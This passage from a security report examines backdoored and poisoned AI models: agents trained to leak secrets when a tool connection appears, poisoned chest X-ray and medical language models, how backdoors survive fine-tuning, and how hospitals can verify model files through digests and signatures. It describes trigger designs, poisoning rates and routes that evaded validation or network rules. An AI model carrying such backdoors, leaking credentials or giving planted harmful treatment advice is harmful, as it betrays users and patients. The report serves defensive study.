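The researchers tested five formats for tool commands in nine situations each, and all 45 combinations went as they expected. In 25 of them, the test was whether the model would try to send the secret. In the other 20, the attack was supposed to fail quietly or do nothing, for instance because the computer had no secret or no network connection, so the result is not a 100% attack success rate. In a separate test behind strict network rules, the secret got out in five of six formats, through a basic network service that the rules had left open.

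The attack succeeded in all 20 trials in which the model was told not to run commands. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 86%, so such instructions are a poor defence but may sometimes work. The unaltered model never tried to send the secret. The model with the adapter passed all 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, and the original passed 11. This rules out severe damage to the model's abilities, but so small a test might miss minor losses.

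The attack generalised only partly. In a command format absent from the training examples, the model acted in two of nine situations. Haryati and Zychlinski tested one model at one size and acknowledge that other models need separate tests.

### When fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model may not remove a backdoor in it, because fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss on the hospital's own examples. If none of these examples contains the trigger, the training does not directly penalise the attacker's output, and the backdoor fades only if the training happens to disturb the weights it depends on.

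Adaptation methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompt learning, which trains a small addition to the model's input, offer little protection against backdoors. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that takes effect when the recipient adapts the model in this way. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in a model without the backdoor, and close to 99% of the time afterward.

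BadBone requires the attacker to guess what the recipient will use the model for. The attacker's training data only has to roughly resemble the recipient's. In one case where the attacker's data were very different, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model became almost useless at its real task, which the recipient would have noticed.

Changing the weights can weaken a backdoor without removing it. MetaBackdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports that a backdoor planted while several parties shared the work of training a model still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training. Such rates may be enough for an attacker. If attempts were independent, a backdoor that worked 40% of the time would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

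A backdoor fades much faster if the recipient's examples contain the trigger and show the right response. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press account of the Anthropic research, reports that 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed it. The researchers knew the trigger and could write examples about it, but a developer who doesn't know it could use millions of examples without including it once. The result therefore doesn't directly support what the account suggests, which is that simple backdoors might not survive the millions of examples in commercial safety training. *Sleeper Agents* gives particular reason for caution, since its hidden behaviours survived safety training.

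Huang and colleagues tested a way round this problem on Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as well. Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original trigger still caused the attacker's action, caused it less often, or caused the defender's chosen action instead.

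Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of what remained of the original attack. The attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The first step always weakened the original attack when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. A defender doesn't know the type of the attacker's trigger but could try several.

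An attacker can weaken this defence by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four of them, the first step erased only about 36%. Further training against the defender's own trigger still brought the original attacks below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the internal calculations of a model that had gone back to answering normally, so harmless behaviour doesn't prove that the backdoor is completely gone.

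These results are encouraging for defenders, but the 56% figure comes from deliberately training another backdoor into the model, which a hospital adapting a model to its letters or scans would not do. The researchers also planted the original backdoors themselves and did not design them to resist this defence. Huang and colleagues mention other work on backdoors built to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. Most importantly, the researchers could measure the original attack afterwards because they knew its trigger. A recipient without the trigger would not know whether the same method had worked, and might not know whether there had been a backdoor to remove.

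### What an attacker needs besides altered weights

An attack success rate starts from the moment the trigger appears. Before that, someone has to choose the altered model, install it and use it in a setting where the trigger will turn up. After that, the output has to do some harm. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one in 50 people who download a model connect it to tools and valuable credentials, and that one in ten of those ever meet the trigger. A backdoor with a 99% success rate would then harm about 0.2% of the people who downloaded it:

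0.02 × 0.10 × 0.99 ≈ 0.002

Haryati and Zychlinski removed that uncertainty by using the tool connection itself as the trigger. Still, their attack could leak a secret only if the agent software would carry out a command without asking anyone, the model could reach the secret, and there was a network route to the attacker.

Lazarus requires someone to change the stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that a compromised account or storage system could provide the access, so a developer's internal models are vulnerable as well as public ones. Microsoft had not seen any attackers use the technique. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on the integrity of AI are "already happening in the wild", but in their example a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1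 model, rather than altering a published weights file.

The experiments show that people with modest resources can hide harmful behaviour in a model, but not how many downloaded models contain it. Since users may take a backdoor's output for an ordinary mistake, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers have not tried. The harm a backdoor could do depends heavily on the access the user gives the model. When Haryati and Zychlinski gave their altered model no tools, it answered the user's questions and never tried to send anything.

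## Tampered models in medical imaging

A chest X-ray model usually has no access to tools. It produces a probability, a place in a worklist or a draft sentence, so a tampered model can harm a patient only if someone relies on a wrong answer. A hospital has several chances to notice the fault before that happens, and how likely it is to do so depends largely on what triggers the fault.

### An altered chest X-ray model in a hospital

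Suppose a hospital downloads a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia, and someone has altered the copy so that it labels X-rays normal when they contain a certain trigger. The trigger might be a mark added to the image, but then someone has to put the mark on a patient's X-ray, which a stranger who only uploaded the model cannot do. The trigger might instead be something the images already contain, such as the look of X-rays from one portable machine or features common in one group of patients. This kind of tampering needs no accomplice in the hospital, but the hospital can detect it by testing the model on its own past cases.

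The hospital could detect either fault when it downloads the file by comparing it with the developer's original, if it has an original it trusts. A scan for hostile code would miss both faults, because the file contains no such code.

Local fine-tuning affects the two faults differently. The hospital's X-rays will not contain the attacker's mark, so that backdoor may survive. The X-rays may well include correctly diagnosed images from the portable machine, each of which trains the model away from the attacker's answer. This second fault may fade if there are many such images, but three or four probably won't be enough. Fine-tuning also changes the file, so a hospital that has not kept its original download can no longer compare it with the developer's copy.

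The hospital then validates the model on past cases, as AI-LAB lets radiologists do. Say it has 2,000 old X-rays, of which 200 show pneumonia, and a sound model would find 90% of those. Only four of the 200 came from the portable machine. If the altered model finds half the pneumonia on that machine and 90% elsewhere, the expected result is:

(0.9 × 196) + (0.5 × 4) = 178.4 of 200 cases

The altered model would score 89.2% on the 200 test cases instead of 90%, and chance alone typically moves a score on that many cases by about two percentage points. Breaking the results down by machine is unreliable with only four cases from the portable machine. A sound model would find two or fewer of the four about 5% of the time, so a hospital that checked 20 machines or patient groups of this size would expect to see one such result by luck. Forty pneumonia cases from the portable machine would be enough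 to tell the models apart, because a sound model would find about 36 and the altered one about 20. The hospital therefore has to pick enough test cases from each machine and group, since a random sample of its archive may contain too few.

Poor scores on one machine would not by themselves prove tampering, because models often do worse on unfamiliar equipment even when no one has tampered with them. Either way, the hospital should not use the model on images from that machine.

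When a model is connected to the image archive, an attacker with access to the archive, or to the link between it and the model, could add the mark to chosen X-rays. Kelly and colleagues describe "flat" hospital networks, on which devices can reach one another with few controls, and note that HL7 version 3, a standard for exchanging medical information as text, relies on other layers of the network for encryption. The connection can also make the attack fail. Software that shrinks an X-ray from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 224 by 224 merges about 80 pixels into each new one, so a very small mark may vanish. Logs of who opened or changed an image could also expose the intruder if someone reviews them.

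If the hospital uses the model for triage, a patient whose pneumonia it misses waits behind less urgent cases. A radiologist still reads the X-ray and can catch the mistake, though perhaps later than the patient needed. If the model drafts reports, a radiologist who disagrees will just correct the draft. Nobody will see a pattern in the errors unless someone collects the corrections and sorts them by machine and patient group.

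Some radiologists will not disagree with an AI tool when they should. In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American societies, Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) warn of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's decision over contrary evidence. They expect people who read scans quickly to be more likely to overlook an AI tool's failure. The risk may be greatest in poorer places where no local radiologist can overrule the model.

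### Backdoors in chest X-ray models

Researchers have planted such backdoors in chest X-ray models, mostly by adding marks to the images. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They put a small black square on 40% of the training images and labelled each of those images as showing one chosen disease and no others. They trained the same network four times and averaged the results.

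The attack succeeded if the model gave a marked X-ray without the chosen disease a probability of that disease at or above a set threshold. With a mark of three by three pixels, the success rate was 99.9% at a threshold of 0.6 and 99.8% at 0.9. The researchers measured ordinary performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On unmarked images, the backdoored network scored 0.851 and the control scored 0.846, so a user who checked only this score would have found nothing wrong.

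These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because each is the highest from any stage of training. At the weakest stage, success at the 0.9 threshold averaged 67.4%. In the control condition, which had no trigger, the chosen disease still passed the 0.6 threshold in up to 57.4% of cases, so the 0.9 threshold gives better evidence of the backdoor's effect.

Nwadike and colleagues also varied how often the mark appeared in the test images. The best overall AUROC stayed at about 0.85 when one image in 1,000 was marked, but fell to 0.76 when one in ten was. An attacker who used the backdoor sparingly could therefore leave the hospital's average almost unchanged.

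The researchers suggest that a radiologist could check a single image with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answer. In their example, the colour moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the mark was, and a radiologist might reasonably question a diagnosis based on that spot. They did not test marks in places where the disease itself could appear, and a map would be less helpful there.

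This backdoor added a diagnosis for a disease the patient did not have. Nwadike and colleagues thought insurers, practitioners and companies seeking drug or device approval might have financial motives to manipulate diagnoses. They cited an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of America's $3.3 trillion in annual health spending. Few people could mark and relabel two-fifths of a hospital's training images unnoticed, but someone who retrains a private copy of a public model avoids this problem because they choose all the examples.

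An attack may also need far fewer images. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, marked 1% of a training set of 4,708 chest X-rays, or about 47 images. The backdoor was designed to make the network label marked X-rays "normal", even if they showed pneumonia, and it worked 98.9% of the time. Ordinary accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for networks trained without the backdoor. But the images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, and the mark covered more than 1% of each. The same mark would be much less prominent on a full-size X-ray, so although the result shows that a small number of images can be enough in principle, 47 might not be enough in a hospital.

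Tamang's preprint also tests two established ways of finding poisoned training images. One found at least 99.5% of the marked X-rays, but it needs the training set, which people who download a model often don't have. The same method flagged nothing in a set of small everyday photographs with 10% poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

Models that write text about an image can carry a different sort of fault. In *BadToken* (2025), researchers trained a backdoored model on 2,000 chest X-rays with descriptions written by GPT-4. When the trigger was present, the model described the X-ray normally and then added harmful treatment advice. This happened on 98% of 50 test images. The advice also appeared on one of the 50 images without the trigger. If the true rate were 2%, a hospital that read the model's output for 200 past cases would have about a 98% chance of seeing the advice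 at least once:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Someone who reads the full text would also notice an unexpected drug recommendation more easily than a finding left out of a false "normal" report.

### Backdoors in medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies four medical foundation models that match images with written descriptions: MedCLIP, BioMedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet. A hospital with few labelled images can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which here means training only a short list of numbers that accompanies the name of each diagnosis.

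BAPLe, an attack from 2024, hides the backdoor in that list of numbers. The attacker trains the numbers together with noise too faint for a person to see, so that the model gives the diagnosis the attacker chose when an image contains the noise. Khan and colleagues report that BAPLe succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and datasets without lowering accuracy on clean images. The attacker can offer the list on a public site such as Hugging Face, or sell it as a service to a hospital that sends in its labelled scans. As with a poisoned adapter, the foundation model itself does not change.

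Khan and colleagues used six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides to test whether a backdoored prompt made for one model would work on another. Some backdoors transferred, but the result depended on the dataset, and transfer from one model to another did not guarantee transfer in the other direction. Using a different model from the one the attacker targeted therefore does not reliably protect a hospital.

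The researchers also propose a repair called DePLe, which trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. DePLe reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than four methods of filtering the images beforehand, and it mostly preserved accuracy. It is also more practical than many other methods because the defender does not need to know the trigger.

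The attacker in this study must publish a backdoored prompt on a public site and then add the noise to images once the model is in use. The second step requires access to the hospital's images.

### A poisoned medical language model

Language models could affect radiology by recommending which scans to order. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of real patient records, paired with either ordinary or deliberately harmful answers. The harmful answers discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, suggested dangerous drug combinations and recommended unnecessary tests.

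A question on one of the three topics was enough to bring out the harmful answers, without any secret mark or phrase in the test notes. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation on MIMIC-III notes.

| Recommendation | Llama 2 70B, ordinary answers | Llama 2 70B, harmful answers | GPT-4, ordinary answers | GPT-4, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 86.6% | 2.5% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
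| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Ultrasound | 22.4% | 81.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| CT | 40.3% | 80.6% | 58.2% | 88.6% |
| X-ray | 47.8% | 75.1% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| MRI | 18.9% | 83.6% | 21.9% | 85.1% |

The altered models gave some advice that could have injured people directly, such as suggesting ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

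Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored about the same on three standard sets of medical exam questions whether they fine-tuned it on harmful or ordinary answers. The exams did not test the behaviour that the attack had changed. A hospital that ran the model on its own notes and counted the recommendations would have quickly noticed the fourfold rise in MRI requests. But the changes grew with the share of harmful examples, so an attacker could use a smaller share to produce a shift that looked like an ordinary difference in clinical judgement. A later version of the study is titled *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*.

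### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Abtahi (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical AI system however large its training set is, usually with a success rate of 60% or more. If so, an insider who added 250 poisoned images over several months could plant a backdoor in a model trained on a million images.

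The evidence for language models is reasonably good, since it includes Anthropic research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. The evidence for medical images is much weaker. Abtahi cites *BadNets* for the claim that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise a network, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million. But the *BadNets* experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs and included no such comparison. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, Abtahi cites a 2018 paper that predates the design by two years.

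The chest X-ray experiments do not establish a fixed number of altered images that an attack needs either. Tamang needed about 47 tiny images. Nwadike and colleagues marked 40% of their training images but did not look for the minimum. Large medical image collections may well offer less protection than their size suggests, but these studies do not show this. The number matters most to someone who has to slip images into another organisation's training data, and little to someone who retrains a downloaded model.

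### Harm to patients

None of these studies reports a patient harmed by a tampered model. Abtahi describes a radiology model that misses pneumonia in one demographic group, but states that this and the review's other scenarios are hypothetical. The paper cited for triggers based on patient groups is about AI recognising race in medical images. It suggests that a network could detect such a trigger, but does not suggest that anyone has planted one. OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes a radiology report on language-model security as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had been reported.

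Harm from a tampered model could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a year that show pneumonia, and its model misses 10% of them, or about 100. A backdoor that hid pneumonia in five of those X-rays would add four or five misses, but the yearly total already varies by about nine or ten by chance. Anyone investigating one of the extra misses might blame the radiologist who signed the report and never check the model.

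To identify tampering, investigators would need the image exactly as the model received it, the version of the model in use that day and an untampered original for comparison. Many hospitals may not keep all three. Abtahi points out that a fault confined to one patient group would resemble known inequalities in health care, which gives it another innocent explanation. Abtahi estimates that discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years. The estimate rests on expert judgement because there is no real case to measure.

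Altering scans leaves the model intact and has to be repeated for every patient, whereas a single altered model can affect everyone whose images contain the trigger. Shared weights can help an attacker alter scans even when the target model's own weights are private. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attacker who refines misleading images on openly available models before sending them to a medical model accessible only through an API.

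### Who is responsible for a model's integrity

Geis and colleagues hold that the people who design and operate AI remain responsible for it, and that radiologists remain ultimately responsible for patient care. They add that the law on liability for harm caused by AI systems was still unsettled. In practice, protecting a model falls mainly to whoever controls its file.

When a hospital buys an AI device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer holds the model's weights and the hospital usually cannot inspect them. American law requires makers of connected devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and to give the FDA a list of the software components. The list may identify the software that runs a neural network, but it can't show what the network has learned. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices addresses this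 problem more directly by including data poisoning among the threats that makers should consider. The hospital still has to control access to its computer network, install updates and monitor how the device performs.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. A company that builds a medical device on a downloaded model would therefore have to consider whether someone had altered the model. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

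Abtahi argues that neither American nor European rules specifically require makers to test medical AI against deliberate attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act prescribes no particular test, but it requires makers to address the threat. The review's sources for this argument are also a poor guide to current rules. The three FDA documents it cites date from 2017 to 2023, and none is the agency's cybersecurity guidance. Its source for the AI Act is a European Parliament web page from 2023, the year before the Act became law.

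A hospital that adapts a public model takes over much of the manufacturer's work. It has to establish where the file came from, test it, keep the original and decide when to accept an update. The uploader may be anonymous and may have no obligations to the hospital. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its maker's duties. It is less clear how this applies to a model used only inside one hospital, because EU law has separate rules for devices that hospitals make for themselves.

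Building a model in-house avoids the risk of downloading a finished model from a stranger, but an insider can still alter the training data. Abtahi says it is a common misconception that in-house development protects against poisoning. Hospitals have smaller security teams than large AI companies, and most still start from someone else's pre-trained network.

Many hospitals would also struggle to audit a model. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, argues that most clinical teams lack the statistical expertise, the software or the time. In the preprint's test, AI agents received a clinical model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 attempts, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11. The audit measured resistance to small changes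 in the input, leakage of training records and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence. It did not test for backdoors, so a tampered model could pass with a high score.

American hospitals can expect some outside help. Tamang summarises November 2025 guidance from a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, which identifies model poisoning as a threat that needs its own defences. A June 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, to obtain security tools, but it does not mention poisoned or altered models.

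### Security advice from radiology societies

The American College of Radiology was one of the seven societies behind the 2019 statement, and Geis worked at the same institute as Allen, who published the case for democratising AI that year. The statement was more cautious about openness, supporting transparency but warning that too much could make a model easier to attack. It also conceded that "radiology as a field has no defense against such attacks", referring to adversarial attacks.

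Geis and colleagues set out questions that anyone responsible for a model should be able to answer, including how to protect it from malicious attacks, how to track versions of the model and its data, how to evaluate its security before clinical use, and how to check that its performance does not decline afterwards. The statement did not supply the methods. Still, a hospital that tracked versions would know which file it had tested and whether it was using the same one.

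*Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology*, a 2025 article by the Radiological Society of North America, gives more practical advice. It summarises a paper by Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues in one of the society's journals, so the recommendations are theirs and not formal society policy. The researchers advise radiologists to use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, keep software up to date, use only tools approved by the hospital's IT department, anonymise sensitive data and take regular security training. They suggest that hospitals run open language models in a private cloud behind a firewall, encrypt patient data and monitor the models for unusual behaviour.

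A firewall could stop a tampered model from sending patient records to an outsider, but not from labelling a pneumonia X-ray as normal, because that answer never has to leave the hospital. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes threats that corrupt a model before a hospital adopts it from attacks on a model in use. Most of the 2025 advice addresses the second kind. The IT department's approval is the main protection against a model that was already corrupt, and how well it protects the hospital depends on what the department checks.

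MedicalExpo reports similar advice from a 2026 session at the European Congress of Radiology, where the overall message was to assume that an attacker will get in and to limit the harm. One speaker, Kelly, recommended keeping urgent work on the hospital's own computers and using the cloud for training and collaboration. For a model that reads X-rays, limiting the harm would also mean having a radiologist read the images the model classifies as normal before a delay could harm the patient.

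## Verifying where a model file came from

Before a hospital's IT department approves a downloaded model, it can check whether the file is the one the developer published. Staff compute a digest of the file, compare it with the developer's, verify the developer's signature over the whole repository and look for that signature in a public log. None of these steps loads the model, so hostile code in the file cannot run. The checks establish where the file came from, but separate tests are needed to show how the model behaves.

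### Computing and comparing a digest

A program calculates a digest from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whatever the size of the file. Suppose the hospital downloads a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each:

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 billion bytes, or about 14 gigabytes

At 500 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for a modern computer, the calculation takes 28 seconds. Changing a single weight alters at most two of the 14 billion bytes but produces a completely different digest. There are 2^256 possible digests, or about 10^77, so an accidental match is not a practical concern. Researchers have built pairs of different files that share a digest under the older methods MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has publicly done so for SHA-256.

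The digest does not show how much a file has changed. Altering one weight, retraining the whole model and correcting a spelling mistake in the file's description all produce a new digest unrelated to the original.

The hospital also needs a trustworthy digest to compare against. An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the digest printed there, as an attacker could have done on the Caffe wiki. The hospital should therefore get the developer's digest through a channel the intruder would have to break into separately, such as the developer's own website or a purchase contract. A match then proves that the hospital has the same file the developer described there.

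### An altered model with a valid digest

An attacker could download the 14-gigabyte model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result under a new name, perhaps as an improved edition. The attacker would then post the altered file's digest on the page. When the hospital downloads the file and computes its digest, the two will match despite the backdoor.

The digest matches because the hospital has exactly the file that the attacker uploaded. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could also have come with a correct digest. Checking the altered model against the original developer's digest would not help, because the hospital expects an improved edition to have a different digest. So the hospital has to decide whose file it wants before it checks a digest.

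### Signatures over every file

A digital signature connects a file to the holder of a key. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce a new one.

To sign a repository, the publisher's software lists every file with its digest and signs the list. The recipient's software recalculates the digests and checks them against the list. This covers the configuration file, the tokenizer and the chat template as well as the weights, so it would detect a change to only the brightness scaling in an imaging model. The recipient should also reject any file that is not on the list, since an attacker could add a start-up script without changing the signed files.

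*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool in April 2025 for signing models of any format or size, so that users can verify where a model file came from. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs the project, whose leads came from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Publishers can sign with their own key pair, with a certificate they issue themselves, or through Sigstore, a public signing service. The signature has the same format in each case.

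Sigstore removes the need for a publisher to protect the same signing key for years. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a fresh key to that account for a few minutes, and the publisher signs the model and discards the key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user who verifies a model has to specify the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. This protects against an attacker using a false name if the user learned the developer's identity from somewhere other than the attacker's model card. A user who copies the identity from that card will get a valid result for the attacker's model.

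A valid signature shows that a model is what its creators signed, including any faults they did not know about. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) slightly overstates this when it says that verification confirms a model is exactly what its creators intended.

### What a public log adds

Sigstore also enters signatures in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can remove or alter an old entry without being detected. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues until one value remains. Any change to an old entry would change that final value, which outsiders have already saved. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular signature by supplying only about 20 digests, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

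An entry in the public log proves that a signature was public by a certain time. The developer can search the log for its own identity and find any signature it did not make. If a hospital accepts only logged signatures, a thief who uses the developer's login to sign an altered model and sends it only to that hospital must log the signature where everyone can see it. Logging does not prevent the attack, however, and the hospital may install the model before the developer checks the log.

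The table compares the checks. It assumes that anyone who controls the download page also updates the digest on it.

| What happened | Digest on the download page | Developer's digest from a separate source | Signature checked against the developer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download was damaged | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| An intruder replaced the file and the digest on the page | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
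| A stranger uploaded an altered copy as the original | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| A thief signed an altered file with the developer's key or login | Misses it | Detects it, if the separate source is still sound | Misses it, though a log may expose it later |
| The developer trained on poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### How many shared models carry signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face or the other open hubs for 2025 or 2026. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says only that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, training data or later changes.

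OpenSSF thanks contributors from Google, Nvidia, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, for their work on model signing. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, NGC, and claims to be the first major model hub to do so. It is also buying Hugging Face, where signing would reach far more users. However, a hub's signature shows less than a developer's, because it only confirms that the file is the one the hub meant to deliver, and the hub may have received that file from someone else.

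Hugging Face repositories use Git, a system for recording changes to files, which lets people sign each saved change, or commit. For a large weights file, the commit contains a small pointer with the file's digest, so the signature covers the weights indirectly. Hubs can also give an account a verified badge after checking that it belongs to the organisation it names. The badge helps users avoid lookalike accounts, but an intruder who takes over the real account gets the badge too.

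The available figures on signed commits are for program code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or similar certificates. People who sign tend to be prominent or careful about security. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits to popular projects between April 2020 and December 2024. A third had correct signatures, but only 9.65% of the 399,520 commits that actual users pushed did. The remaining commits presumably came from automated accounts or from GitHub's website, which can sign on a user's behalf.

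Most models on open hubs may have no signature from their maker, though this is a guess based on how people publish code. A signature also protects recipients only if they verify it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of routine verification in the code they studied.

### Microsoft and Nvidia's advice on unsigned models

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, October 2026) announced a joint Microsoft and Nvidia paper on open-weight models. Help Net Security quotes that paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one originally published before testing what it does. The paper argues that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

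The argument is sound for backdoors, since an altered model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Following this order is also practical, because once a hospital knows that its file is identical to the developer's, it can use other people's tests of that file. Otherwise, a favourable published evaluation may be of a different model.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, but do not say they must reject the model. For a hospital, a useful record would include the model's source, version and date, the digest of the file as it arrived, and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The digest lets the hospital confirm later that it is still running the file it tested, though it cannot show that the file was sound on arrival. Recording the risk might also lead the hospital to limit the model's access to tools and patient data.

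This advice could become less effective if most of the models a hospital considers are unsigned, because staff would write the same entry for nearly every download and might stop treating it as a warning. Nvidia has a commercial interest in signing, since it sells services around a catalogue that already offers it, but that does not weaken the argument for checking a file's origin.

Microsoft and Nvidia also tell organisations to monitor for new variants of a model after deployment, and for changes to the repositories that distribute it. Their follow-up work has focused more on how models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia launched a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December. Partners are contributing evaluations, further training to improve safety, and ways to detect and reduce risks. The two companies'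 list of risks is also now part of a public index that compares the safety of models. A good score on that index applies to an organisation's copy only if it is the same model that was tested.

### Swapped checkpoints inside the developer

A valid signature gives no protection if someone altered the model before the developer signed it. During training, developers save many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and copy them between machines for further training, testing and release. An insider could replace one of these files, and the developer would then unknowingly sign the altered model.

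Banerjee and Aarne include the training and deployment systems in their definition of AI integrity. Their first line of defence is to secure those systems with access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. Developers could add signed checkpoints to this defence. The training system would sign each checkpoint as it saved it, and the next machine would reject any file with a wrong signature or digest. The signatures would form a record from training to the final file. An insider who replaced a file would also need the signing key to get it past these checks, so the developer should keep the key away from people who can change the files.

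The same check could run each time a company loads a model into a hosted service, where customers have no file to check themselves.

Banerjee and Aarne regard swaps as a lower priority than poisoned training data, which signed checkpoints would not stop. They note that RAND, an American research organisation, has produced a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that nobody has produced an equivalent framework, with defined security levels, for protecting their integrity. They recommend that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology create voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for developers.

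### Why a signature cannot vouch for the training

A dishonest developer can put a valid signature on a backdoored model, and so can anyone who steals the developer's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes the point about stolen keys for a scheme with a different purpose, in which a developer encrypts its weights and releases the decryption key only to approved computers. In that scheme, a valid signature cannot show whether it was made with an authorised key or with one that an attacker extracted from the hardware.

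*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines language models whose developers release the weights, training data and training code. Users can check digests and signatures for all of these, but they cannot in practice confirm that the data and code produced the weights. Running the same training twice does not give the same weights, so a different digest from a second run does not show that the released weights came from other data or code. Users of open-source software, by contrast, can often rebuild a program from its code and get an identical file.

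Zingg and colleagues review several ways to close this gap. In one group of methods, the developer saves evidence from the training run for others to check, but this evidence is not robust enough. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the data still take too much computing to produce. In another method, a verifier repeats the training. This has worked for models of about one billion parameters, but it takes too much computing for the largest models.

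In attested training, the important parts of the process run inside a protected area of a processor, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that area. The user has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. Researchers have also documented physical attacks on such chips, according to Help Net Security.

### Records for derived models

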